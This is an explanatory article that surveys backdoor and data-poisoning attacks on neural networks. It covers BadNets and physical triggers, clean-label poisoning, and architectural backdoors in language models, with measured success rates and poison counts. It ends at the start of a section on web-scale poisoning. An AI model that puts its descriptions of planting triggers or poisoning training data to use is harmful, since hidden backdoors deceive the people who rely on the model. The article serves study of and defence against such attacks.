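# Backdoor attacks on neural networks, from image classifiers to language models, and why attacks on the architecture were little studied

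## What a backdoor in a neural network is, and what "black-box" and "white-box" mean

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. The trigger is a feature the attacker chose in advance, such as a sticker in a photograph or a word in a sentence. When the trigger is present, the network behaves as the attacker intended, but otherwise it does its ordinary job about as well as a network without a backdoor. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

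Training a large neural network takes a lot of computing, so many users pay someone else to do it, or download a finished network and adapt it. Either way, they risk getting a network with a backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that whoever does the training can return a network that passes the user's checks but misbehaves when a trigger appears in its input. It was one of the first two papers on such attacks, both from 2017. Defences followed a year later, and *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences alone.

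Most of this research concerns backdoors in a network's learned parameters. A backdoor can also be built into the network's architecture, but far fewer researchers have studied this kind.

### A small classifier

The definitions below all use one invented example, a supermarket scale with a camera. A small image classifier classifies the fruit on the scale as one of ten kinds, so that the till can charge the right price.

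The classifier is a function, $F_\Theta$. It takes a photograph $x$, which to a computer is just a long list of pixel values, and returns ten probabilities, one for each kind of fruit. The scale goes with the highest. On the way from input to output the numbers pass through a series of layers, and in the plainest sort of network, which Gu and colleagues use for their definitions, layer $i$ computes

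$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the list of numbers that came out of the previous layer. The layer multiplies it by $w_i$, adds $b_i$, and puts the result through a fixed function $\phi$ that is not a straight line. (Without $\phi$, any stack of layers would collapse into a single one.)

The weights are the numbers that the network learns in training, all the $w$ and $b$ together, written $\Theta$. (Strictly speaking, the $b$ are "biases", but the distinction matters little here.) An engineer fixes the architecture before training starts: the number and size of the layers, the operations they perform, and the connections between them. When the scale weighs a mango, it carries out a list of operations in order, called the computational graph. The architecture determines which operations are on that list, and the weights are numbers that the operations use.

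Training starts from random weights and a pile of photographs $x_i$ with correct labels $z_i$. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far each answer is from the label, and the training algorithm looks for the weights that make the total loss as small as it can:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i).$$

Nobody writes down what a mango looks like for a neural network, so nobody can simply read the weights and check that its rule for mangoes is right.

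Suppose a second supermarket wants the same scale. It could use the classifier as delivered, fine-tune it by training the existing weights further on photographs of its own fruit, or retrain it from scratch, keeping the architecture but starting from new random weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) use these three situations to study how long a backdoor survives. They point out that the third is realistic because practitioners copy model definitions from open-source projects all the time.

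### Backdoors, adversarial examples and plain sabotage

Suppose the person who trained the scale's classifier wants to buy mangoes at the price of bananas. The classifier recognises all ten kinds of fruit correctly, except that it identifies anything with a certain sticker as a banana.

Gu and colleagues state this as two conditions. Let $\mathcal{P}(x)$ be $1$ if the input $x$ contains the trigger and $0$ otherwise. First, the backdoored weights $\Theta^{adv}$ must be accurate enough on the user's own test photographs that the user accepts the model. Second, for every $x$ with $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$, the answer must be one that the attacker chose and that an honestly trained network would not have given. The attack is targeted if the attacker specifies the answer (such as "banana") and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

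People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which also make a classifier give wrong answers. An adversarial example is an input that someone alters after training to fool a network that nobody has tampered with; Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". To use one, a shopper would have to find a pattern that happens to make this particular scale identify an item as a banana, and the pattern may look odd. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose any convenient sticker and build the reaction to it into the network.

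Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, also distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples by noting that a trigger is fixed in advance, while adversarial changes vary from one input to the next. This is usually true, but Gu and colleagues mention "universal" adversarial patterns that work on many images at once, so a safer test is whether anyone altered the model. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to remain possible even if someone finds a full defense against adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to detect properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

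The other neighbour is poisoning that merely lowers accuracy. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples, and it is one way to plant a backdoor, but attackers have also used it for plain sabotage. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US standards institute NIST, describe an early case from 2008: researchers filled spam messages with words from legitimate email, so that a filter trained on them began to reject good mail. Attacks of this sort usually show up in the standard measures of performance, because they make the whole model worse. A backdoor must not do that. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, treat the preserved normal function as the key difference between the two. (Vassilev and colleagues also list a third kind of poisoning, which changes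 the answer on a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger.)

### How researchers measure a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, those without the trigger, that the model gets right. If the scale correctly names the fruit in 9,300 of 10,000 ordinary photographs, its clean accuracy is 93%.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For example, if the scale is given 1,000 photographs of fruit other than bananas, all with the sticker on, and classifies 970 of them as bananas, the attack success rate is 97%.

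Triggered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose that 25 of the 30 stickered photographs that did not get the attacker's label get their true label, and the other 5 get a different wrong label. Triggered accuracy is then 25/1,000, or 2.5%. The attacker wants this number low and the other two high.

The attack success rate can overstate the effect of a backdoor. If 100 of the 1,000 photographs had already shown bananas, a scale with no backdoor would have labelled most of those as bananas and scored nearly 10%. Some researchers therefore count only inputs whose correct label is not the attacker's. Even then, a clean model will sometimes give the attacker's label by mistake, and adding a trigger to a text can change what the text means. Sheng and colleagues cite experiments on text classifiers in which the attack success rate was around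 20% although the training data contained no poison. A success rate of 30% is therefore hard to interpret without a clean model's score on the same inputs.

The usual success rate can't be calculated for an untargeted attack, because there is no chosen label to count. Bober-Irizar and colleagues instead report triggered accuracy and its ratio to clean accuracy. In *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, Miah and Bi (2024) present an attack that makes a text classifier guess, and they measure the share of triggered inputs on which its answers look random.

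Triggered accuracy also has a minimum, because even a model reduced to guessing is sometimes right. With ten equally common kinds of fruit, a scale that guesses is right about one time in ten, and with two kinds it is right about half the time. Clean accuracy can therefore be at most about ten times the triggered accuracy with ten kinds, but only about twice with two. A higher ratio on a ten-way task than on a two-way task doesn't show that the attack was better made.

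### Why ordinary tests show nothing

A supermarket that tested the scale on its own photographs before buying it would measure 93% accuracy and be satisfied. High accuracy on such a test is the first of Gu and colleagues' two conditions, and the attacker can meet it without seeing the supermarket's photographs, by making a good fruit classifier. Omar (2023) concludes more generally in *Backdoor Learning for NLP* that accuracy on held-out data cannot by itself reveal a backdoor.

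Suppose that the sticker turns up by chance in one ordinary photograph in 100,000. A test set of 10,000 photographs will most likely contain no example of it. If it did contain one, the scale's mistake on it would go unnoticed among 700 ordinary mistakes. More testing of the same kind would hardly help, because a million photographs would contain about ten stickers, among 70,000 errors. Clean accuracy measures what the model does when $\mathcal{P}(x)=0$, so it does not measure the backdoor, which affects what the model does when $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$.

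The supermarket also has no version of the scale without the backdoor to compare it with. If the backdoor lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 93%, the supermarket would have no way of knowing.

### Three ways in, two places to stay

An attacker can put a backdoor into a model through its training data, its weights or its architecture. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on detecting such attacks, uses this division, as does *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper on a new attack.

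An attacker with access to the training data can add photographs of stickered mangoes labeled "banana". When the victim trains the network, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, which now includes the loss on the poisoned photographs. A network of reasonable size can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples, so it learns to name ordinary fruit correctly and to classify stickered fruit as a banana. An attacker with direct access to the weights can change them without poisoning the data. An attacker with access to the architecture can alter the network's operations or connections so that the response to the trigger is built into the computation rather than learned in training.

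An example from Gu and colleagues shows how the last two differ. They suggest that the easiest backdoor to imagine is a small second network that runs beside the normal one, detects only the trigger, and overrides the answer when the trigger is present. But in their scenario the user specifies the architecture and would notice an extra network, so the attacker has to find weights that produce the same effect within that architecture.

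These three routes can put a backdoor in only two places, the weights and the architecture. Poisoned photographs are not part of the finished scale, but their effect remains in its weights. The same is true of tampering with the training code, which Abad and colleagues list as a route alongside data and weights, though they do not list the architecture. A weight backdoor is thus any backdoor stored in the weights, whether it got there by poisoned training or by direct editing. An architectural backdoor is stored in the architecture, so it does not depend on the learned weights.

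Suppose the second supermarket retrains the model from scratch on clean photographs as a precaution. This replaces the weights and so removes a weight backdoor, but it leaves an architectural backdoor in place because the supermarket has kept the architecture. Fine-tuning is less reliable against weight backdoors. It starts from the attacker's weights, so it may erase the backdoor, weaken it or hardly affect it.

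### Two questions behind "white-box"

In computer security, a black box is a system that one can use but not look inside, and a white box is one whose insides are open to view. For backdoors, we also need to specify who can see inside.

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" can describe the attacker's access. Black-box poisoning is data poisoning by an attacker who neither sees nor controls the model or its training. A white-box attacker can read or change the model itself. Since this can mean the weights or the architecture, it helps to specify which every time.

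The terms can also describe the access of an inspector who is trying to find the backdoor. A white-box detector can read all of the model's weights and its whole architecture, while a black-box detector can only feed in inputs and look at the outputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a paper on backdoors that rest on cryptography, uses the terms this way, and notes in a footnote that they perhaps more typically describe the power of the person who planted the backdoor.

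The attacker's access to the network is independent of the defender's. Someone who slipped photographs into a public collection and never saw the scale is a black-box attacker, even if the supermarket can read the full file of weights. A manufacturer who set the weights by hand is a white-box attacker, even if the supermarket can only send photographs to the manufacturer's server and get answers back. So "a white-box backdoor" could mean one that an attacker needs inside access to plant, or one that a defender cannot find more easily with inside access.

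Attackers also can't always change what they can see, and papers differ on whether "white-box" refers to knowledge or control. Vassilev and colleagues define it by knowledge alone and list separately what an attacker can control. In *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), the white-box attacker knows the victim's architecture and what its data look like, but can only poison the data. *FAROS* (2026) distinguishes the two terms by control. It deals with federated learning, in which many participants train one model together, each on its own data. A black-box attacker can alter only local training data, while a white-box attacker has more control over the process.

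### Neglected, or the usual case?

These terms have led researchers to contradict each other about which attacks are well studied. Miah and Bi write that black-box backdoor attacks are well explored, while white-box ones have "hardly been thoroughly investigated". Three years earlier, Li and colleagues had written that most of the leading backdoor research makes white-box assumptions. Sheng and colleagues went further in 2022 and called almost all backdoor attacks on language-processing models white-box. Omar agreed in 2023, but in wording so close to Li and colleagues' that it hardly counts as independent support. Another survey from that year, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), also classifies most of the attacks in one of its categories as white-box.

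Li and colleagues use "white-box" differently from Miah and Bi. Li and colleagues mean an attacker who puts a backdoor into a model and then publishes the model for others to download. That attacker controls the training or the weights, as Gu and colleagues' attacker did in 2017. Miah and Bi mean an attacker who changes the architecture. In their abstract, they go directly from the neglect of white-box attacks to a backdoor inside the architecture. They also acknowledge in their introduction that most existing attacks alter trained weights, so they can hardly think that nobody had studied access to the weights.

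Sheng and colleagues' claim that "almost all" attacks are white-box needs careful reading because they define the term broadly, requiring the attacker to have access to only part of the training data. At least 14 of the 22 attacks in their summary table manipulate only data, and Miah and Bi would call those 14 black-box.

Usage of "black-box" and "white-box" has drifted so far that researchers may disagree about which term fits an attacker who can add a small number of poisoned examples to the training data but knows nothing about the model.

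| Source | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Miah and Bi | black-box | the attack works through poisoned data |
| Omar | black-box | the attacker does not know the architecture or weights |
| *FAROS* | black-box | the attacker can alter only local training data |
| Li and colleagues | grey-box | the attacker controls a little of the data and does not know the model |
| Abad and colleagues | grey-box | the attacker can inject examples but cannot control the training |
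| *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* | often white-box | the attacker can manipulate the training data |
| Sheng and colleagues | white-box | the attacker has access to part of the training data |

For Abad and colleagues, the label also depends on how the poisoned pictures reach the training set. They call an attack black-box if the attacker puts stickers on real stop signs and hopes someone photographs them for the training set, but grey-box if the attacker inserts the pictures directly.

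So counting the "white-box" papers in the surveys cannot show whether researchers neglected anything. The narrower claim, that attacks on the architecture were little studied, holds however "white-box" is defined. Sheng and colleagues allow in principle for an attacker who changes a model's structure, but the manipulations they describe concern word representations, loss functions and outputs, and none is an architectural backdoor. In 2026, the TrojAI report still describes backdoors in the architecture as "less common" than the other kinds.

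## The 2017 BadNets experiments with a street-sign classifier

Gu and colleagues at New York University asked what a dishonest supplier could do to people who outsource the training of a neural network or download a trained one.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already studied poisoning attacks in 2012 on support vector machines, a simpler kind of learner. In 2016 Shen and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the data for a jointly trained neural network and made it misclassify one class 99% of the time. Their network would have failed an ordinary accuracy test, but Gu and colleagues wanted one that would pass.

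### What the attacker could change

In the outsourcing case, the user chooses an architecture and sends a description of it to a trainer, who sends back the weights. A malicious trainer can't change the architecture, but can do almost anything else during training as long as the network passes the user's accuracy test: add examples with false labels, change the settings of the training algorithm, or set the weights by hand.

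In the download case, the attacker publishes a network and a stranger adapts it. This attack is harder because the backdoor has to survive training that the attacker does not control, and the adapted network must also do well on the new task.

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors with poisoned examples, and researchers often treat BadNets as the founding work on data poisoning with triggers. The attacker also ran the training, however, so this was not strictly black-box poisoning. For some networks, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before the training error would settle, which an attacker who can only add images to somebody else's data could not do.

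The ban on changing the architecture rests on the assumption that the user would notice an addition, which Gu and colleagues repeat in their 2019 journal version. This assumption is fair when the user outsources training, but weaker when the user downloads a trained model, because the architecture may well come from the same stranger as the weights.

### Handwritten digits

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and a small network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in a spot that is dark in every ordinary image. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies of some training images, gave them false labels, and trained the network again.

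They tested all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some networks fell slightly. Even the least successful of the attacks failed on only 0.09% of triggered images.

A more demanding version of the attack made the network read every triggered digit as the next one, so that a 3 became a 4. The network then had to recognise the digit and, when the trigger was present, give a different answer from its normal one. The obvious design uses two digit-recognising networks and a third that picks between them, but the ordinary small network learned both tasks within its fixed architecture. It mislabelled more than 99% of triggered images as intended, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor. The ban on changing the architecture therefore barely limited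 the attacker in this experiment.

When the researchers looked inside, they found filters in the first layer (small pattern detectors) that appeared to do nothing except recognise the trigger.

### Stop signs

The second experiment was closer to a dangerous real-world attack. It used Faster R-CNN, a leading object detector at the time, which finds regions of a picture that may contain an object and then classifies each region. The training data were 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three broad classes: stop, speed limit and warning. As triggers, Gu and colleagues tried a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted these digitally onto training pictures of stop signs and relabelled the signs as speed-limit signs.

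| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The backdoor reduced clean accuracy by less than 1% with the yellow square, not at all with the flower, and by 2.9 points with the bomb, although people usually quote the loss for the whole experiment as less than 1%. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell more than overall accuracy, by as much as 12 points with the bomb. A user who compared the network class by class with an honestly trained one might have become suspicious, but few users who outsource their training have an honest network for comparison.

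In a variant of the attack, the network learned to give any sign with a sticker a randomly chosen wrong label. With the yellow square, its accuracy on stickered signs fell to 1.3%, while a network without the backdoor still classified 82.0% of the same signs correctly. Guessing among the three classes would be right about a third of the time, so the backdoored network still recognised the signs and had learned to answer wrongly. Its accuracy on signs without stickers was 86.4%, a loss of 3.6 points, which the paper calls marginal.

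Finally, they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They made sure that no cars were around, and took the note off afterwards.)

### From American to Swedish signs

For the download case, Gu and colleagues first trained a backdoored network on US signs, as an attacker would. Then, as a user would, they adapted it to Swedish signs with the method that tutorials of the time recommended. They kept the early layers, which turn a picture into general features such as edges and shapes, and trained new final layers on clean Swedish pictures. Most of the attacker's layers therefore kept their weights.

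The backdoor survived because the last of the layers that the user kept contained three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. Those neurons responded to stickers on Swedish signs too. The sign network had no first-layer filters devoted to the trigger, perhaps because signs appear at many sizes and angles.

| Swedish network | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
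|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons amplified | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The average drop of 25% reported in the paper's abstract comes from the last row of the table. Before releasing the US network, the researchers amplified the neurons that respond to the sticker, which brought accuracy on stickered signs 25 points below the honest network's. Poisoning alone produced a gap of less than 9 points. The amplification also lowered clean accuracy, by 3% according to the researchers, though their table shows a drop of 4.4 points against the honest network. Because amplifying the neurons meant editing weights directly, the best-known figure from this experiment is not a result of data poisoning alone.

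A later experiment supports the explanation that the backdoor survives in the layers the user leaves alone. Yao (2020), in *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis, tested a backdoor in face recognition that was designed to survive this kind of adaptation. It worked nearly every time while the user trained only the final layers. Once the user's training reached further back than the layer holding the backdoor, the success rate fell to zero. The catch is that training more layers takes more data, and people adapt existing networks precisely because they have little. (Bober-Irizar and colleagues later used BadNets as a baseline when they tested what survives full retraining.)

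### How model repositories checked their files

An attack through downloads has to get the backdoored network to the user, so Gu and colleagues looked at how repositories protected their files. The usual safeguard is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If a model's page lists one, a user can recompute it from the downloaded file to check whether anyone has swapped the file.

The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of trained networks, had poor integrity checks. The 2019 version of the survey found no hash on 20 of the 27 model pages it examined. One popular model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned this. The researchers guessed that the owner had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. Caffe's download script checked hashes correctly but failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most people were probably downloading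 by hand.

Keras, another popular framework, fetched its models automatically and was supposed to check them. The researchers replaced a stored hash with zeros, and Keras loaded the model anyway. They traced this to a bug and reported it. The survey covered only the checks and did not search the models for backdoors.

Gu and colleagues advised treating models like other software. Users should get them from trusted sources over channels that protect files in transit, and repositories should let the people who train models sign them digitally. These measures would stop somebody from swapping a clean network for a backdoored one, but a dishonest trainer could still put a valid signature on a backdoored network. For that case they called for ways to detect backdoors in a trained network, and suggested starting with the parts that never become active on the user's test images.

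### Real objects as triggers

The Post-it photograph is the part of BadNets that people remember, but it is also the paper's weakest evidence, since it shows only one sign with one note. The attack success rates above 90% all come from stickers added digitally. The researchers scaled these to the size of the sign but could not rotate them to match its angle, because the dataset did not record angles. They did not measure how often a real note would work at different distances, in different light, from the side or from a moving car. Yao describes the physical evidence in BadNets as "a single experiment". Also in 2017, another group's small trial with real glasses had mixed results, with success rates as low as 60% for sunglasses and 20% for eyeglasses.

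The first large test came from the University of Chicago. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects such as sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings, and used them to poison face-recognition networks. This was black-box poisoning, in which the attacker could add photographs but did not control training and knew nothing about the network.

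Six of the seven objects worked. On one of the three networks, they succeeded at least 98% of the time, though white tape succeeded only 81% of the time on another. Earrings failed, with 69% success on the first network and a clear loss of clean accuracy. The researchers suspected that the earrings failed because of their position, since a face-recognition network relies mostly on the middle of the face. To test this, they moved the objects digitally. Earrings placed on the face succeeded 99% of the time, and the success rate for sunglasses fell from 99% to 81% when they were moved off the face.

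To get these results, the attacker had to supply a large share of the training data, between 15% and 25%. Blur, compression and noise did little to stop attacks that used the larger objects, but the researchers added all three to the pictures by computer. Four existing detectors also did badly, partly because some detectors look for unusual neuron activity, and a real object activates many of the same neurons as an ordinary photograph.

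Wenger and colleagues concluded that physical backdoors are a serious threat. Yao, one of those colleagues, apparently used the same photographs in the thesis but concluded more cautiously that attacks with real objects are much harder than the literature suggests. Changing the lighting (again by computer) made little difference, but poor image quality often mattered, and everyday objects could set off the backdoor by accident. Yao photographed the volunteers in 26 common accessories, such as hats, scarves and masks, and more than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time.

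These accidents weaken the rule that ordinary tests don't reveal backdoors. Test sets include people in hats, and a network that keeps mistaking them for the same colleague would soon attract attention. Yao also found a way to spot the poisoned photographs before training. A clean, publicly available face network groups photographs by who is really in them, so a photograph with a false name ends up among photographs labelled with a different name. This method flagged all 12 poisoned datasets that Yao tried and neither of the two clean ones, although all 14 drew on the same ten volunteers.

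Physical backdoors have proved harder to make work on road signs than on faces. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) showed that a backdoor trained on a trigger with a fixed position and appearance becomes far less effective when either changes, as both do in front of a real camera. *FIGhost* (2025) tested a trigger on traffic signs and found that it fails at long range, because the sign takes up too little of the picture, but argues that a car has to come close enough to read the sign anyway.

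Findings also differ on whether digital stickers can stand in for real ones during training. Wenger and colleagues found that networks poisoned with digitally added sunglasses and bandanas reacted to the real objects. But *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which digitally trained triggers carried over poorly to physical ones, including on traffic signs. These findings could both hold if the result depends on the task, since a face in a portrait varies much less in size and angle than a roadside sign.

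Dunnett and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers count successes. An object detector can report two things in the same place, so a triggered object may get both the attacker's label and its true one. One earlier attack had success rates above 99% on everyday objects, yet the detectors still reported the true object in 45% to 76% of cases. Gu and colleagues' street-sign model was also a detector, and their tables do not show how often it reported a stop sign alongside the speed-limit sign.

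Researchers are still working on physical triggers for object detectors. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes backdoor research on object detection as "still in its early stages" and says the first physical trigger in that field was a T-shirt, overlooking the Post-it used in 2017. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug as the trigger and reports that it works across varying distances and camera views. Dunnett and colleagues found that poisoned data alone was unreliable against detectors, even when they used much more of it. They therefore gave their attacker control of the training, as Gu and colleagues had done nine years earlier.

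## Poisoning image classifiers without access to the model

In Gu and colleagues' attack, the attacker ran the training. Four months later, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that this wasn't necessary. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted backdoors in face-recognition networks just by adding a few photographs to the training data.

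Chen and colleagues give the example of an office door that opens for certain faces. The attacker wants the system to mistake anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses for an employee with access to most rooms. This attacker does not know the network's architecture or weights, has seen none of the training photographs and cannot control the training. The attacker can only add a small number of photographs to the training set, each labelled with a name of the attacker's choice. Chen and colleagues call this black-box poisoning.

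The attacker must also be able to choose the labels, however, and someone who posts photographs on the web can't normally decide how a company labels them. The researchers therefore imagine an insider, such as a dishonest member of the team that collects the data. They mention that an insider could also change the model's weights and architecture directly, but set this aside because it takes a much stronger attacker. So the idea of a backdoor in the architecture was already around in 2017, but poisoning looked more realistic.

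### Fifty-seven photographs among 600,000

The training data were about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people. The main network, DeepID, was trained from scratch and recognised 97.83% of clean test photographs. The attacker had never seen the training set but had very similar photographs from a separate part of the same collection.

| Trigger | Poisoned photographs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
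| One particular person's face | 5 | 100% |
| Random pattern over the whole picture, faint in training | 115 | above 97% |
| Sunglasses or black-framed glasses | 57 | around 90% |
| Sunglasses, faint in training | 57 | above 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, faint in training | 57 | 7.25% |
| Black-framed glasses, faint in training | 577 | above 90% |

With 57 poisoned photographs, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time for both kinds of glasses when they were fully visible in those photographs. People usually quote this result as about 50 photographs for a success rate above 90%. When the glasses were faint, 57 photographs were still enough for the sunglasses but not for the black-framed pair, perhaps because it covers less of the face. The attack with five photographs used one person's face as the trigger, so nobody else can use it.

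Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98% with either pair of glasses, about the same as without the poison. The researchers counted an attack as successful only when the network's confidence was above 85%. Other glasses and patterns never set off the backdoor, though they did not try hats, scarves or other everyday accessories, which Yao later tested with the bandana backdoor.

Fifty-seven photographs are only about 0.01% of the training set, but they are a much larger share of the photographs with the target's name. The average person in the collection had about 470 photographs, so 57 more would make up roughly a tenth of that person's total.

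The figure is also for glasses that the researchers added digitally. In their small trial with real glasses, the attacker had to supply real photographs as well as edited ones. With real sunglasses, two of the five volunteers reached 100% after 40 poisoned photographs, while the other three were below 100% even after 200.

Chen and colleagues tested whether starting from a network that somebody else had already trained on clean faces would protect a user. They took VGG-Face, a larger network, and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. This gave some protection against the faint sunglasses, which now needed 1,154 photographs to succeed more than 95% of the time, but little against the random pattern, which succeeded almost every time with only 11.

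### Why a network learns the trigger

If someone poisons the supermarket scale's training data with stickered fruit labelled "banana", training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i) + \sum_j \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x'_j), t),$$

where the first sum covers the ordinary photographs, the second covers the stickered photographs $x'_j$, and $t$ is the attacker's label.

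The second sum is tiny, but training reduces it too, because a large network can fit nearly everything in its training set (DeepID got 99.94% of its clean training photographs right). The network could memorise every stickered mango and pear separately, but a detector for the sticker is simpler, because all of these photographs are labelled "banana". The detector also adds almost nothing to the first sum, since ordinary photographs hardly ever contain the sticker.

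So few examples are enough because, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, training algorithms change the weights most in response to examples that the network gets wrong. A stickered mango labelled "banana" produces a large error until the network learns about the sticker, while an ordinary mango that the network already recognises has little effect.

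They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They put a trigger on pictures of one class and left the correct labels in place, so a bird with the trigger was still labelled "bird". The attack mostly failed. Even with the trigger on a quarter of a class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network does not learn every pattern that goes along with a label. It could already recognise the birds by their wings and beaks, so the trigger did not help it reduce its errors.

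### Whether anyone would notice the wrong labels

The attack depends on wrong labels, so a person who looks through the photographs would notice a frog labeled "bird".

Chen and colleagues tried two automatic checks, and both failed. Counting the photographs per person did not reveal the poisoning because the counts were already very uneven. Removing the 5% of pictures that differed most from the average picture removed no poisoned ones. But this second check ignored the labels, and poisoned examples are recognizable by the mismatch between picture and label.

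Turner and colleagues tested whether poisoned pictures could be detected by their mismatched labels. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to rank a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned, by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst fits included about 20 poisoned pictures, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. This would be enough to alert a careful inspector but not to clean the data, because about 80 poisoned pictures would remain, and in the same paper 75 were enough to plant a backdoor.

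### Poison with correct labels

Attackers can avoid the objection by using correctly labelled pictures, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack in which someone else does the labelling. The attacker changes a picture of a dog so slightly that a person would still call it a dog, but the network represents it much as it represents one particular picture of a fish. A network that learns to call the changed picture a dog then calls that fish a dog too.

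The attacker picks one picture in advance and leaves it unchanged. Because this attack uses no trigger, it is strictly speaking not a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues list it as a separate kind of poisoning.

When the user trained only the last layer of an existing network, a single poisoned picture was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. The task was easy for the attacker because the layer, with 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 examples to fit, was bound to fit the poisoned one as well.

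Training all the layers made the attack much harder, because the early layers changed too and learned to tell the altered picture from its target. A single poisoned picture then failed, but 50 poisoned pictures of dogs succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird.

Shafahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this by posting pictures online and waiting for someone to collect them. But their attacker needs to know the model's weights to work out how to change the pictures. The researchers consider this reasonable because so many people build on the same few public networks. Their attack still requires much more knowledge than Chen and colleagues' attack, in which the attacker knew nothing about the network.

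In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu (2019) noted that earlier clean-label attacks had worked only with complete knowledge of the victim's model, and presented poison that also works on models unknown to the attacker. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first success against networks that the victim trains from scratch.

Turner and colleagues extended poisoning with correctly labelled pictures to backdoor attacks. Their failed experiment had shown that a network doesn't learn the trigger when it can recognise the picture without it. So they made the pictures harder for a network to recognise, though not for a person, and then added the trigger. With 75 such pictures, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes, and accuracy on clean pictures did not noticeably change. With a fainter trigger, the attack needed at least 300 pictures, or 0.6% of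 the training set.

To see whether the network relied on the trigger, they measured its error on the poisoned pictures during training, both with and without the trigger. The error with the trigger was as low as on clean pictures, or lower, but without it the error stayed high until the end of training. When they poisoned every picture in a class, the network relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the whole class without it.

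| Attack | What the attacker knows about the model | Who chooses the labels | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | nothing | the attacker | yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | architecture and weights | an honest labeller | no |
| Turner and colleagues, main experiments | architecture and training method | labels are correct | yes |
| Turner and colleagues, weaker attacker | only roughly what the architecture is | labels are correct | yes |

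The weaker attacker in the last row prepared the poison with a different kind of network and a different collection of pictures. This made the attack less effective, but it still worked much better than just putting a trigger on correctly labelled pictures. Knowing the model therefore helps this attack but is not essential.

An attacker who keeps the labels correct needs more pictures for a weaker effect. Correct labels may also make the backdoor easier to stop. *HaS-Nets* (2020), which presents a defence that works during training, reports cutting the success rate of one version of this attack on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 12%. There is also little evidence that people would overlook the pictures, since Turner and colleagues only looked at samples themselves and found that the labels fitted.

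### Whether outsiders can reach the data

All these experiments start with the poison already in the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, saw this as the gap in hundreds of earlier papers and asked whether an outsider could get poison into a training set.

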